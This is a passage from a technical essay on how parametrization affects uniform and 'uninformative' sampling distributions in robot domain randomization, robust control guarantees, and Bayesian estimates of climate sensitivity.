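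This rule gives the same distribution in every parametrization. If φ is another name for the parameter, the chain rule gives ∂/∂φ = (dθ/dφ)·∂/∂θ, so I(φ) = I(θ)·(dθ/dφ)². Taking square roots,

√I(φ) = √I(θ)·|dθ/dφ|,

which is exactly how a density changes under the rule for densities. One engineer can apply Jeffreys' rule to μ and another to 1/μ or ln μ, and they will agree about every event.

However, they must also agree on the measurement. Suppose an engineer estimates the wheeled robot's friction μ from its stopping distance d, which is proportional to 1/μ, with a normally distributed error of fixed size s. For an error of this kind, √I is the slope of the measured quantity divided by s. The slope of d is proportional to 1/μ², so the Jeffreys prior is too, and V = 60%. If the error is instead proportional to the distance, then ln d has an error of fixed size. The slope of ln d is proportional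 to 1/μ, so the prior is log-uniform and V = 38.7%. Other ways of measuring friction give the other results that uniform sampling gave earlier.

| What the engineer measures | Size of the error | Jeffreys prior over μ | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force needed to drag a known weight | Fixed | Constant | 20% |
| Tilt at which an object slides | Fixed | 1/(1 + μ²) | 27% |
| Stopping distance | Proportional to the distance | 1/μ | 38.7% |
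| Stopping distance | Fixed | 1/μ² | 60% |

Jeffreys' rule replaces the choice of parametrization with a choice of instrument. This is an improvement if a particular measurement matters to the task. For example, an engineer who only cares about friction differences that noticeably change the stopping distance has a reason to use the last row. But someone who samples because no measurement exists has to imagine one, and the friction of the floor doesn't depend on which instrument they imagine.

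Information and symmetry arguments can also give different priors. Suppose a simulator randomizes a sensor's constant bias and the level σ of its normally distributed noise, with σ between 0.5 and 8 mm. The joint Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/σ², which gives noise levels below 1 mm a probability of 53.3%. Jaynes (1968) treated the same kind of problem by shifting the bias and rescaling the noise separately, which gives 1/σ and a probability of 25%. If one instead rescales all the readings, including the bias, symmetry also gives 1/σ². As with Bertrand's chords, the answer depends on how one translates the symmetry into equations.

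Statisticians developed *reference priors* partly because of such difficulties with several parameters. A reference prior maximizes the information about the parameters that a long series of measurements is expected to provide. For a single parameter and a well-behaved measurement, it is the same as the Jeffreys prior, and for the sensor it is proportional to 1/σ. With several parameters, the statistician also has to rank them by importance, and in some problems the ranking affects the prior. A reference prior still depends on the type of measurement.

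Unknown probabilities, such as those in the Markov models that certification papers use, have a different kind of symmetry. Jaynes imagined a population of people with conflicting beliefs about a probability p, who all receive the same evidence and therefore multiply their odds, p/(1 − p), by the same factor. If the distribution of beliefs stays the same whatever the factor, its density must be proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is uniform over the logarithm of the odds.

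For the channel that loses between 5% and 25% of its messages, and the robot that fails when the loss exceeds 20%, Jaynes's density gives V = 15.6%. The Jeffreys prior for counting lost messages is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)) and gives 20.1%. A uniform distribution over p gives 25%. All three treat losses and deliveries alike, so this symmetry does not single one out. Jaynes regarded the uniform distribution as correct for someone who started from his density and then saw one success and one failure. The right distribution therefore depends on exactly what a person knows, and saying that they know "nothing" is not precise enough to determine it.

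### Entropy needs a reference measure

Another proposal is to choose the distribution that is as spread out as the available information allows. Entropy measures this spread. For a finite list of outcomes with probabilities pᵢ, it is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and it is largest when all outcomes are equally probable. For a continuous parameter x with density p, the analogous formula is the differential entropy,

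H(x) = −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx.

If y is another parametrization, its density is p(x)/|dy/dx|. Taking the average of minus its logarithm gives

H(y) = H(x) + E[ln |dy/dx|].

The entropy therefore shifts by the average logarithm of the Jacobian. Changing from kilograms to pounds shifts the entropy of every distribution by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which one has the most entropy. Changing from mass to log-mass shifts the entropy by −E[ln m], which is larger for distributions that favor light objects.

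Changing the parametrization can reverse which of two distributions has the higher entropy. Between 0.5 and 8 kg, the distribution that is uniform over mass has an entropy of 2.01 in the mass parametrization, compared with 1.71 for the log-uniform one. In log-mass, the same two distributions have entropies of 0.75 and 1.02. In each parametrization, the distribution that is uniform in that parametrization has the higher entropy, so maximizing entropy only reproduces the engineer's choice of parametrization.

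Jaynes did not consider differential entropy the right measure for continuous quantities. In the 1968 paper, he started from a finite set of points and let them become ever denser, which leads to

H_c = −∫ p(x) ln(p(x)/w(x)) dx,

where w is the limiting density of the points. This entropy is the same in every parametrization because p and w change in the same way. If the engineer knows only the limits of the range, however, the distribution with the largest H_c is proportional to w itself. As Jaynes noted, w already has to express complete ignorance, and he used symmetry to find it. So for a bare range, maximizing entropy adds nothing to the choice of w.

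Maximum entropy is more useful when the engineer knows more about the masses. Suppose the engineer knows from records that objects in the arm's range average 2.71 kg. With w uniform over mass, the distribution with the most entropy falls off exponentially, and V is 18.0% for the arm that flings away objects below 1 kg. With w uniform over log-mass, the distribution with the most entropy is still log-uniform, because the log-uniform distribution already has this average, so V stays at 25%. Knowing the average narrows the range of V from 6.7–25% to 18.0–25%.

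### Training methods that maximize entropy

Several methods of domain randomization use entropy to widen the sampling distribution while the controller learns. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* introduces DORAEMON, which starts with parameters near the center of their ranges and maximizes the distribution's differential entropy while requiring the controller to succeed at a set rate, 50% in most experiments. Each new distribution must also stay close to the last one, so that training doesn't suddenly become too hard.

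In the simulated benchmarks, each parameter (a mass, size, damping or friction) has its own Beta distribution over a fixed range. The program rescales each range linearly to [0, 1], so the same distribution still has the most entropy. If the controller succeeds often enough everywhere, the method ends with a uniform distribution over the original parameters.

The effect on wide ranges is considerable. One of the benchmarks, a running robot called HalfCheetah, has surface friction between 0.02 and 0.78. DORAEMON starts near the middle of this range, at 0.40, but the middle in log-friction corresponds to a friction of 0.125. A uniform draw has a 14% chance of falling below 0.125, and a log-uniform draw has a 50% chance. By the formula for the shift, maximizing entropy over log-friction would be the same as maximizing entropy over friction plus a bonus of −E[ln μ], which is larger when floors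 are more slippery.

DORAEMON's good results do not depend on its final distribution being neutral. In all six simulated benchmarks, its controllers succeeded more often than controllers trained on a fixed uniform distribution, even where DORAEMON ended up with the uniform distribution. The researchers attribute this to the gradual increase in difficulty. On the real robot that pushed a box, DORAEMON succeeded in 60% of trials and the best competing method in 47%. However, the simulated success rates come from uniform draws over the original parameters, so failures on the most slippery floors would barely lower HalfCheetah's score.

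A simpler test suggests that the parametrization sometimes hardly matters for training. A cart had to balance on a slope of unknown steepness, and beyond a certain angle its motor was too weak to hold it. DORAEMON produced different distributions of the angle for different required success rates, but every controller learned to balance the cart on all the slopes where this was possible. When one controller can handle every feasible value, weighting those values differently need not change what it learns.

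*Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (Curtis, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate Beta distributions with a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns simple random numbers into draws from a complicated distribution. A flow can represent dependencies between parameters, for example when a task is feasible only if two of them are both low or both high. The method, GoFlow, maximizes the expected reward plus α times the differential entropy, minus a penalty for changing the distribution too quickly. It matched or outperformed the other methods on every simulated task, including robot walking and gear insertion. The score was the share of 4,096 uniformly drawn parameter settings on which the controller passed a reward threshold.

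The learned distribution still depends on the parametrization, however flexible the flow is. Suppose the controller is fixed, the flow can represent any distribution, and the penalty for quick changes no longer matters. The best distribution over x is then proportional to exp(J(x)/α), where J(x) is the expected reward at parameter value x. If the engineer had measured the entropy in a different parametrization y, the best distribution over x would be proportional to exp(J(x)/α)·|dy/dx|. For a mass between 0.5 and 8 kg, switching from mass to log-mass multiplies the density at the lower end by 16 relative to the upper end, just as it does without any learning.

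*Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Boitel and Zhang, 2026) uses a similar flow to train a thermostat controller on simulated buildings with 25 parameters. The program draws candidate buildings uniformly, improves them with a few optimization steps and scores each one. The score rewards good control, penalizes physically implausible buildings, and adds a bonus proportional to −ln p, where p is the flow's current density. The flow then shifts toward high-scoring candidates.

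On a simulated building zone that differed from the nominal one, Boitel and Zhang's controller had energy and discomfort costs 51.4% lower than those of a controller trained without randomization, but 46.6% higher than those of a controller that knew the altered zone's exact model. On the nominal zone, its costs were 8.7% higher than those of the controller trained without randomization.

Their penalty for implausible buildings adds information about which parameter values belong together, and it doesn't depend on the parametrization, because a given heat pump has the same efficiency however the engineer describes it. The uniform candidates and the bonus do depend on the parametrization. If the engineer replaced a heat capacity that varies by a factor of ten with its logarithm, −ln p at the lower end of the range would rise by ln 10, or about 2.3, relative to the upper end, and the flow would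 favor buildings that heat up and cool down quickly.

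## Is the uniform distribution a safe choice because it is the worst case?

Arguments from symmetry, information and entropy are all meant to identify the right distribution. Control engineers also have a defense of uniform sampling that doesn't require the real parameters to be uniformly distributed. It assumes only that the controller would fail no more often under any other plausible distribution. The failure rate under uniform sampling is then an upper limit on the real failure rate.

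Barmish and Lagoa (1997), in *The uniform distribution*, proved that this is true under certain conditions. Their result, the uniformity principle, concerns the good set, which contains the parameter values at which the controller meets its specification. The conditions are:

- The parameters are independent, and each has a known range with its nominal value in the middle.
- The density of each parameter is symmetric about the nominal value and never rises with distance from it.
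- The good set is convex and centrally symmetric, so if a deviation from the nominal values is acceptable, the opposite deviation is acceptable too.

The uniform distribution then gives the lowest probability of success among all distributions that meet the first two conditions. In their 2002 tutorial, Lagoa and Barmish present this as a solid rationale for the folk theorem "When in doubt, use the uniform distribution."

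Suppose the arm lifts manufactured objects with a nominal mass of 4.25 kg, and each object can be up to 3.75 kg lighter or heavier than that. The controller succeeds for masses between 1 and 7.5 kg. If mass is drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 8 kg, the success probability is 6.5/7.5 = 86.7%. If the density instead rises linearly from zero at 0.5 kg to a peak at the nominal mass, then falls linearly to zero at 8 kg, the success probability is 98.2%. No distribution that meets the conditions gives less than 86.7%.

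This would make a scenario certificate much stronger. If we conclude from 299 uniform draws without a failure that V is at most 1%, the same bound holds, with the same confidence, for every distribution in the class. Parameters can also vary over wider ranges than in classical robust control, which requires success at every parameter value. In Lagoa and Barmish's example with 12 uncertain coefficients, the classical theory guarantees stability only if every coefficient stays within 0.021 of its nominal value. If the deviations can be as large as 0.03, the system is still stable with probability at least about 99.7% for every distribution in the class.

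### Why the widest distribution is the worst

*Worst-case distribution analysis of stochastic programs* (Shapiro, 2004) gives a short proof that starts from a theorem by Khintchine. The theorem implies that any density that meets the second condition is a mixture of uniform densities centered on the nominal value. A program can therefore draw from it in two steps, first choosing a random half-width t and then drawing uniformly from −t to t. For the density with straight sides, for example, the program would choose half-widths with a probability proportional to their size.

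The success probability of the mixture is the average of the success probabilities of its uniform parts. An average can't be lower than all of its terms, so at least one centered uniform distribution has a success probability no higher than the mixture's. With several independent parameters, each parameter has its own half-width, and the parts are uniform distributions over boxes.

The worst box is the full range. If we cut the good set into thin slices perpendicular to one axis, the slice through the center is the largest and the slices never grow on the way out, because the set is convex and symmetric. Widening the box along that axis therefore adds only slices that are no larger than the ones already inside, so the share of the box that is good cannot rise. The same is true for every axis.

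### Good sets with other shapes

The first two steps of the proof apply to a good set of any shape. It is therefore enough to check uniform distributions over boxes around the nominal values (the truncation principle), though the worst box may be smaller than the full range.

For example, suppose the arm's only problem is a vibration that makes it drop objects weighing between 4.75 and 5 kg. A uniform draw over the full range gives V = 0.25/7.5 = 3.3%. But if the objects were uniformly distributed between 3.5 and 5 kg, which is also symmetric about 4.25 kg, V would be 0.25/1.5 = 16.7%. The uniform distribution over the full range would then understate V by a factor of five.

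Lagoa and Barmish found a similar effect in an electrical circuit with two uncertain capacitors. One capacitance ranges from 0.755 to 1.695 microfarads and the other from 0.75 to 4.55. The output must never exceed 96.3 volts after a sudden change in the input. With uniform draws over the full ranges, the circuit stays within this limit with probability 0.6912. The probability is only 0.486 in the worst case, where the capacitances vary by only 0.17 and 0.275 microfarads around the middle of their ranges. Lagoa and Barmish call the first figure "more than 50%" larger than the second, but the printed numbers give 42%.

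More precise manufacturing could therefore make this circuit fail more often. Zhang, Lagoa and Barmish (1998), in *Probabilistic robustness*, set out to show that such counterintuitive cases occur in physical systems and not only in theory.

The worst-case distribution for an average can leave the most uncertain parameters fixed. Lagoa and Barmish describe a network of nine resistors, three of which can deviate from their nominal values by 80% and the other six by 10%. The average output voltage, as a share of the input, is highest when the three most uncertain resistors are held at their nominal values and only the other six are drawn at random. That average is 0.1864, compared with 0.1554 when all nine are drawn uniformly.

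The uniform distribution is still the worst case for some good sets that are neither convex nor symmetric. This holds if moving any of the parameters toward their nominal values never turns a success into a failure. Lagoa and Barmish call such a set unirectangular. The spring and damper from the earlier example meet this condition when the specification requires a damping ratio of at most 0.7. The violation probability of 7.6% for uniform draws over stiffness and damping is therefore an upper limit for all independent distributions whose densities are symmetric about the middle of each range and never increase away from it.

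For a convex but lopsided good set, Lagoa and Barmish count a deviation as a success only if the opposite deviation also succeeds. This gives a lower bound on the worst-case probability of success. For a system of four blocks with eight uncertain springs and dampers, they used it to place that probability between 99% and 99.5%.

### Two results for failure sets of any shape

Bai and colleagues objected that the sets of interest in control are generally not convex and symmetric. They proved two other results in favor of the uniform distribution, neither of which depends on the shape of the failure set.

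The first concerns a tester who wants to know the size of the failure set. Suppose the arm fails on masses that cover a total of 0.5 kg out of the 7.5 kg range, or 6.7%, but nobody knows where they lie. Log-uniform draws give a V from 2.3%, if the arm fails on the heaviest objects, to 25%, if it fails on the lightest. Uniform draws give 6.7% in every case. No other distribution has a lower maximum V or a higher minimum V.

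But this is true only because the example measures size in kilograms. Suppose instead that the failures cover one doubling of mass, a quarter of the range in log-mass. Log-uniform draws then always give V = 25%, while uniform draws give between 6.7% and 53.3%, depending on which doubling contains the failures. The theorem covers this case too, and Bai and colleagues comment that the worst-case distribution is "whatever distribution is used to define 'volume'". An engineer cannot use the theorem to choose between mass and log-mass, because applying it requires already having chosen a measure of size.

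The second result is about finding the worst value of some quantity, such as a robot's largest tracking error. The error is a Lipschitz continuous function of the parameters, so it changes by at most L times as much as the parameters do. One draw within ε/L of the point where the largest error occurs is therefore enough to find that error to within ε. If the sampling density is low in some region, the largest error might be there, and the tester would need many draws to find it. A uniform distribution has no regions of low density, and Bai and colleagues conclude that it needs the fewest draws in the worst case.

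The proof does not account for points near the edges of the box, whose neighborhoods lie partly outside it. Take one parameter between 0 and 1, and suppose that a draw must land within 0.1 of the worst point. A uniform draw has a 20% chance of doing so if that point is in the middle, but only 10% if it is at an end. A density that rises in a straight line from 0.9 in the middle to 1.1 at both ends raises the lower figure to 10.8%. This reduces the number of draws needed for 95% confidence from 29 to 27, so the uniform distribution is close to optimal here, but not quite optimal.

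A larger problem is that when there are many parameters, even the best distribution needs too many draws to find the worst case. In *Why does Monte Carlo Fail to Work Properly in High-Dimensional Optimization Problems?*, Polyak and Shcherbakov (2016) calculated that finding the largest sum of n numbers, each between −1 and 1, to within 5% with 95% confidence takes 119 uniform draws for one number, about 12 million for five and about 11 trillion for ten. This does not contradict the zero-failure test, which puts an upper bound on the failure rate but doesn't find the worst failure.

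The second result also depends on the parametrization, but in a more useful way. Its argument supports uniform draws over mass if the engineer knows how much the tracking error can change per kilogram, and log-uniform draws if the engineer knows how much it can change per doubling of mass. Knowledge of how the controller responds can therefore be a reason to choose one parametrization for a search, but it is not evidence of how often each mass occurs.

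### The same defense in log-mass

The uniformity principle requires the density to be symmetric about the nominal value and the nominal value to be in the middle of the range. Both requirements depend on the parametrization. For a range of 0.5 to 8 kg, the middle is 4.25 kg if the parameter is mass, 2 kg if it is log-mass (2 is four times 0.5 and a quarter of 8), and 0.94 kg if it is 1/mass.

For a single parameter, the uniform distribution is the worst case whenever the good set is an interval that contains the middle of the range. The controller that succeeds between 1 and 7.5 kg meets this condition in both mass and log-mass, so an engineer using mass and another using log-mass can both apply the theorem to the same arm.

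| Parametrization | Middle of the range | Success for a uniform draw | Lowest success in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4.25 kg | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Log-mass | 2 kg | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| 1/m | 0.94 kg | 46.2% | 0% |

An engineer who works in mass can prove that success is at least 86.7% in the worst case, but a log-uniform draw gives 72.7%. These results are consistent because the proof covers only distributions that are symmetric about 4.25 kg, and the log-uniform density over mass falls steadily from 0.5 kg to 8 kg. An engineer who works in 1/m has a different problem, because the middle of that range corresponds to a mass on which the arm fails. The class of distributions symmetric about that middle value includes the one in which every object has that mass, and the arm would then never succeed. A uniform draw over 1/m is therefore not the worst case in its own class.

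The classes for mass and log-mass have no distribution in common. An object is equally likely to be above or below 4.25 kg in the first class, and above or below 2 kg in the second. A distribution could satisfy both conditions only if no object weighed between 2 and 4.25 kg, which is impossible under the rule that the density never rises away from the middle. Choosing a class therefore means choosing a parametrization.

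The same problem arises with an average in the mass-on-a-spring example. Because 1/k is a convex function of the stiffness k, the uniform distribution gives the highest average of 1/k within the class for k. But log-uniform draws over the same range and uniform draws over 1/k, which both fall outside that class, gave higher averages. An engineer who treated the average from uniform draws over k as the worst case could therefore underestimate the spring's average stretch.

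*Probabilistic enhancement of classical robustness margins* (2000) drops the symmetry requirement and assumes only that the density has a single peak at the nominal value. A journal paper of the same title (2003) shows that if the good set is convex, one needs to check only a finite number of distributions. For one parameter whose nominal value is good, the worst case is a uniform distribution between the nominal value and one end of the range.

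This lets the engineers agree on a nominal mass, but not on the guarantee. If the nominal mass is 2 kg, the worst distribution for the arm is uniform between 0.5 and 2 kg in all three parametrizations. The lowest probability of success is then 66.7% if the distribution is uniform in mass, 50% if uniform in log-mass and 33.3% if uniform in 1/m. The guarantees differ because the engineers still disagree about which of these quantities is uniform.

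### Tolerances, payloads and floors

The conditions are most plausible for manufactured parts. Lagoa and Barmish motivate them with a capacitor that has a nominal value of 50 microfarads and a range from 30 to 70. They assume that the factory is equally likely to miss the nominal value in either direction and makes small errors more often than large ones. Measurements of a batch could confirm both assumptions.

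The parametrization matters little if the tolerance is narrow. For a part that can be 10% above or below its nominal value of 1, the midpoint of the range corresponds to a value of 1 in the original parameter, 0.995 in its logarithm and 0.99 in its reciprocal, so a density that is symmetric in one of these is nearly symmetric in the others. The capacitor has a wider range, and its three midpoints are 50, 45.8 and 42 microfarads, so the engineer needs to know in which parametrization the errors are symmetric.

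Manufactured parts can also violate the independence assumption. Suppose each of an arm's two links can be up to 1 kg too light or too heavy, and the motor copes as long as the total error is at most 1 kg in either direction. With independent uniform errors, the arm works 75% of the time. If one supplier makes both links and they always have the same error, it works only 50% of the time, although each error is still uniform. The 75% is a worst case only among independent errors.

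For payloads and terrain, there is usually no reason to assume that the conditions hold. A warehouse robot's objects are not made to a target weight of 4.25 kg, and light objects may be far more common than heavy ones. A walking robot may cross mostly dry concrete and occasionally ice, so its friction coefficient would have two peaks, neither necessarily in the middle of the range. The midpoint is only the average of two limits that an engineer chose. Uniform sampling is then not guaranteed to be the worst case, and the engineer would need to consider a different set of distributions to find one.

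### Should a robustness guarantee involve probabilities at all?

Some control theorists reject the whole approach. Willems wrote *Probability in Control?* in response to Campi's defense of randomized methods, *Why is resorting to fate wise?* (2010). He accepted that randomization is useful in cryptography and for computing integrals, but argued that robust stability means stability for all values of the uncertain parameters, so a probability of stability is of little use. He also complained that engineers seldom explain what their probabilities mean or where the numbers come from.

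Willems could not think of a convincing case in which designers know how often each version of a system occurs but cannot measure the one they are controlling. Mass production seems to be such a case. A company may measure the motors of a few hundred drones and then install the same controller in 100,000 others, because calibrating each one would cost too much. But that company has data, so it does not need to assume a uniform distribution.

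In *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007) argued that worst-case methods do not avoid probability, because they ignore everything outside the assumed range. They compared two controllers for a simple system with two uncertain parameters, both normally distributed. The first controller stabilizes the system everywhere in a box that contains 91% of the probability, while the second fails in about 0.02% of the box's volume. Yet the first has a 2.3% probability of being unstable, 112 times the second's, because it fails just outside the box, where the second usually still works. In another example, the box contains 99% of the probability and the ratio is 22,000.

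Chen and colleagues' example is a good argument against the view that a worst-case guarantee removes all risk, but it is an equally good argument against uniform sampling from a box. Uniform draws from the same box would give V = 0 for the first controller and V = 0.02% for the second, and so would favor the first, which fails 112 times as often. Chen and colleagues could identify the better controller only because they assumed normal distributions, which extend beyond the box.

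They also give an example in which the parametrization determines whether the range of possible values is bounded. When a tank drains through an outlet, the water level returns to its steady value at a rate inversely proportional to the square root of the water's height. If the height is between zero and two meters, its range is bounded, but the rate grows without limit as the height approaches zero. An engineer can therefore sample the height uniformly, but no uniform distribution covers all the possible rates.

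Willems thought probabilistic guarantees could legitimately serve as something like certificates that a device works well under benchmark conditions. These conditions need not match actual use and may not even be possible in the real world. An engineer can defend a uniform distribution as such a benchmark without claiming it is the worst case, but must then state the parametrization as part of the benchmark.

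## What happened when climate modellers sampled simulator parameters uniformly?

Climate scientists met the same problem with much larger simulators. A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into cells, and many processes, such as cloud formation, are too small for the cells to capture. The model approximates these processes with simplified formulas, whose parameters nobody knows exactly. In a perturbed-parameter ensemble, scientists run the model many times with different values of these parameters. They often want to know the model's climate sensitivity, the long-run rise in the Earth's average surface temperature if carbon dioxide in the air doubles.

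At a 2004 workshop, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, heard about two early ensembles. According to the IPCC's *Describing Scientific Uncertainties in Climate Change to Support Analysis of Risk* (2004), experts at Britain's Hadley Centre picked 29 poorly known parameters and gave a range for each. They ran 53 versions of the model, usually moving one parameter to an end of its range. The other project, climateprediction.net, used idle time on home and office computers to run thousands of versions, with low, middle and high values of six parameters in all combinations. Their climate sensitivities ranged from less than 2 °C to more than 11 °C.

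The share of model versions with a sensitivity above, say, 4.5 °C depends on how the scientists sampled the parameters, so it isn't necessarily the probability that the real sensitivity is that high.

### Ice fall rate or ice residence time

Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007) note in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions* that a modeller can specify either how fast ice falls through a cloud or the inverse, how long the ice stays there. The simulations are identical either way, but sampling the fall rate uniformly gives "completely different results" from sampling the residence time uniformly.

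Suppose the cloud is 1,000 meters deep and the ice falls at 0.5 to 2 meters per second, so it stays in the cloud for 500 to 2,000 seconds. If the program draws the fall rate uniformly, the ice falls more slowly than 1 meter per second in a third of the model versions. If the program draws this residence time uniformly instead, the ice does so in two thirds of them.

Measurements of real ice might not settle the question. Stainforth and colleagues point out that the model's fall rate is at best tenuously related to the speed of any real piece of ice, because it stands in for everything the model leaves out. An engineer can weigh an object, but no instrument can measure the best value of a number that exists only in a simplified formula. The softness of a simulated contact between a gripper and an object poses a similar problem.

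Stainforth and colleagues conclude that even a complete exploration of the parameters would produce distributions with no obvious relation to real-world probabilities. They prefer to report the range of results and treat it as a lower bound on how wide the uncertainty could be. An advantage of the range is that it stays the same whether the modeller uses a fall rate or a residence time, provided the ensemble reaches the extremes.

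### Uniform in sensitivity or uniform in feedback

Other climate scientists hoped to use observations to turn such ensembles into usable probabilities. They used Bayes' theorem, in which the probability of a sensitivity S given the data is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood, which is the probability of the data if the sensitivity were S. They needed a prior, and many chose one that was uniform in S.

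The sensitivity has a natural rival, the feedback strength λ, which measures how much more heat the Earth loses to space for each degree of warming. Doubling the carbon dioxide traps about 3.7 watts per square meter, and the Earth warms until the extra loss balances this, so

S = 3.7/λ.

Sensitivity S and feedback λ are therefore reciprocals, up to a constant. If S lies between 0.37 and 10 °C, λ also lies between 0.37 and 10 in its own units. Before any data come in, the probability that sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C is 57% under a uniform prior in S but 4.7% under a uniform prior in λ.

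David Frame and Myles Allen compared the two priors in a paper for the IPCC's *Workshop on Climate Sensitivity* (2004). They ran a simple climate model with sensitivities from 0.17 to 20 °C and weighted each run by how well it matched the 20th-century warming from greenhouse gases and the heat the oceans had absorbed. With a prior uniform in λ, the 95% upper bound, which the sensitivity has a 5% chance of exceeding, was about a third of the bound with a prior uniform in S.

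The prior had so much influence because a very sensitive climate takes longer to warm up. By the end of the 20th century, a planet with a sensitivity of 10 °C would not have warmed much more than one with a sensitivity of 6 °C, especially if its oceans absorbed heat quickly. The observations fit both values nearly equally well, so how probable each one was depended largely on the prior. A prior uniform between 0.17 and 20 °C puts about half of its probability above 10 °C.

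A version of this work was published in 2005. In *Correction to "Constraining climate forecasts"*, Frame, Booth and colleagues (2014) raised its upper bound on sensitivity under a uniform prior in sensitivity from 11.6 to 14.5 °C, after finding that likelihoods had been confused with probabilities and the dates of the ocean data had been misread.

The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report of 2007 used priors uniform in climate sensitivity, which had a large effect on at least one published result. Piers Forster and Jonathan Gregory had estimated the climate feedback λ from yearly changes in temperature and in the Earth's heat balance, with a method equivalent to a nearly uniform prior in λ. The IPCC restated their result using the same measurements but a uniform prior in sensitivity. Lewis (2014), in *Paper justifying AR4’s use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*, reports that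 this raised the 95% upper bound from about 3.5 °C to 14.2 °C and the median from about 1.6 °C to 2.4 °C.

### A prior for the quantity of interest

Frame and Allen recognized the problem as the wine-and-water version of Bertrand's paradox. Their solution was to ask why anyone wants to know the ratio. Someone who has drunk a glass of the mixture cares how much wine was in it, so the principle of indifference should be applied to the amount of wine and not to either ratio.

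They argued that, for the climate, sensitivity is the relevant quantity only if carbon dioxide stays at its new level for a very long time. If people keep cutting emissions and the concentration falls again, peak warming depends more closely on the transient response, which is the warming at the moment of doubling when carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year. A uniform prior on the transient response gave a median sensitivity of 2.5 °C and a 10–90% range of 1.3 to 4.5 °C. Frame and Allen noted that this range was close to the IPCC's traditional range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, but the agreement is weak support for the prior because the traditional range was partly based on judgment.

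James Annan and Julia Hargreaves objected that the rule contradicts itself. Suppose someone measures a positive quantity X as 2 ± 0.5, where 0.5 is the standard deviation of a normally distributed error. With a uniform prior in X, the probability that X is above 3 is 2.3%. Another person might care about X⁴, perhaps because some kind of damage grows with the fourth power of X. X⁴ is above 3⁴ exactly when X is above 3, but with a uniform prior in X⁴, the probability of this event is 7.8%.

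The second figure uses a uniform prior in X⁴, which has a density proportional to X³ when expressed in terms of X. This density is 27/8, or about 3.4, times as high at X = 3 as at X = 2, so it shifts the result upward. The two people have seen the same measurement and claim to know nothing else, but they disagree about X because they want to use it for different purposes.

The objection is decisive if the prior expresses a degree of belief, because a policymaker's interest in long-run warming doesn't make the climate more likely to be sensitive. Frame and Allen's rule makes more sense if the distribution expresses importance, one of the two interpretations that Campi and colleagues allow for a sampling distribution. How much weight an error deserves can depend on what the user wants to do. But then the 5% above the upper bound is a share of importance, not a 5% chance of extreme warming.

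Both sides accept the paper's central conclusion, that differences between prior assumptions explain much of the disagreement about upper bounds. In their correction, Frame and colleagues stood by that conclusion but did not defend the rule of choosing a uniform prior in the quantity of interest.

### The Jeffreys prior

Nic Lewis, who had alerted Frame and colleagues to their error, proposed using the Jeffreys prior, which gives more probability to values that the measurement can easily distinguish from nearby ones. Each further increase in sensitivity changes the observed warming less, so the prior falls steeply as sensitivity rises. In Lewis's reanalysis, which also estimated how quickly heat mixes into the ocean, the prior density at a sensitivity of 5 °C was less than a hundredth of its peak.

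Lewis expected most climate scientists to find such a prior ridiculous, because it seems to rule out high sensitivities in advance. The defense is that other methods give the same answer. Frame and colleagues had started from probability distributions for the observed warming and the heat capacity of the climate system. Converting these into a distribution for sensitivity with the change-of-variables rule for densities requires no further choice of prior, and it gave the same result as the Jeffreys prior. A method that uses only likelihoods and no prior gave almost the same result. All three medians were 2.4 °C. A prior uniform in sensitivity and in ocean mixing raised the median by almost half and the upper bound nearly threefold.

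This agreement is less independent than it looks because, as Lewis acknowledges, starting from a probability distribution for the observed quantities already amounts to choosing a prior for them. The match with the likelihood method is stronger evidence, because it suggests that intervals calculated with the Jeffreys prior would contain the true value about as often as stated if scientists repeated the measurements many times. But a policymaker wants to know how probable a high sensitivity is given the one set of measurements that exists, and a method can be accurate over many repetitions without answering that question.

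Annan and Hargreaves (2020), in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, reject the Jeffreys prior because it assigns zero probability to events about which the observations are uninformative, which they call a "see no evil" approach. A thermometer that cannot distinguish a sensitivity of 8 °C from one of 12 °C gives no reason to believe that both are impossible.

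Annan and Hargreaves find no principled basis for a prior uniform in S, and add that a prior uniform in λ would be as easy to defend and equally wrong. A prior uniform in S also needs an upper limit. Without one, the probabilities after seeing the data may not add up to a finite total, because the observations may not rule out zero feedback, which would mean unlimited warming. The usual limit is 10 °C, which they consider hard to justify.

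They prefer to state a prior openly, base it on existing knowledge, and show how the result changes under other priors. They illustrate the value of background knowledge with a man who drops a stone from head height. A stopwatch with a standard error of 0.25 seconds times the fall at 0.60 seconds. Anyone who treats this reading as the center of a normal distribution for the true time must conclude that the man has a 16% chance of being shorter than 60 cm, and the same chance of being taller than about 3.5 m (the paper prints 4.5 m). If we start from the known distribution of men's heights instead, the estimate stays at about 1.75 m, because the stopwatch adds almost no information.

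For climate sensitivity, one of the priors they try is half of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very long tails. Its density is proportional to 1/(1 + (S/5)²), so it gives a 50% probability to sensitivities above 5 °C and excludes no high value. The corresponding prior for λ has the same shape, because this distribution, like the log-uniform, keeps its form when one takes the reciprocal. However, someone still has to choose its scale, which here is 5 °C.

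Background knowledge helps only if it is independent of the data. Lewis complains that priors based on expert opinion tend to perpetuate the existing consensus. Experts who have seen the temperature record would also count it twice if they used it to update their prior. This problem doesn't arise with the man and the stone, because our knowledge of how tall men usually are doesn't come from the stopwatch.

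### What observations can correct

Much of the disagreement about priors came to matter less as evidence accumulated. *Using multiple observationally-based constraints to estimate climate sensitivity* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2006) used Bayes' theorem to combine several independent lines of evidence, and found that this greatly reduced the uncertainty. *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011) includes the abstract of a later paper by Annan and Hargreaves, which put the 95% upper bound on climate sensitivity close to 4 °C under assumptions they considered reasonable, and certainly well below 6 °C.

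We can illustrate this by calculating the upper bound for a hypothetical measurement of λ. Suppose that the measured value is 1.23, which corresponds to a sensitivity S of 3 °C, and that S lies between 0.37 and 10 °C. Suppose also that the error is normally distributed and that better data reduce it from 0.4 to 0.1.

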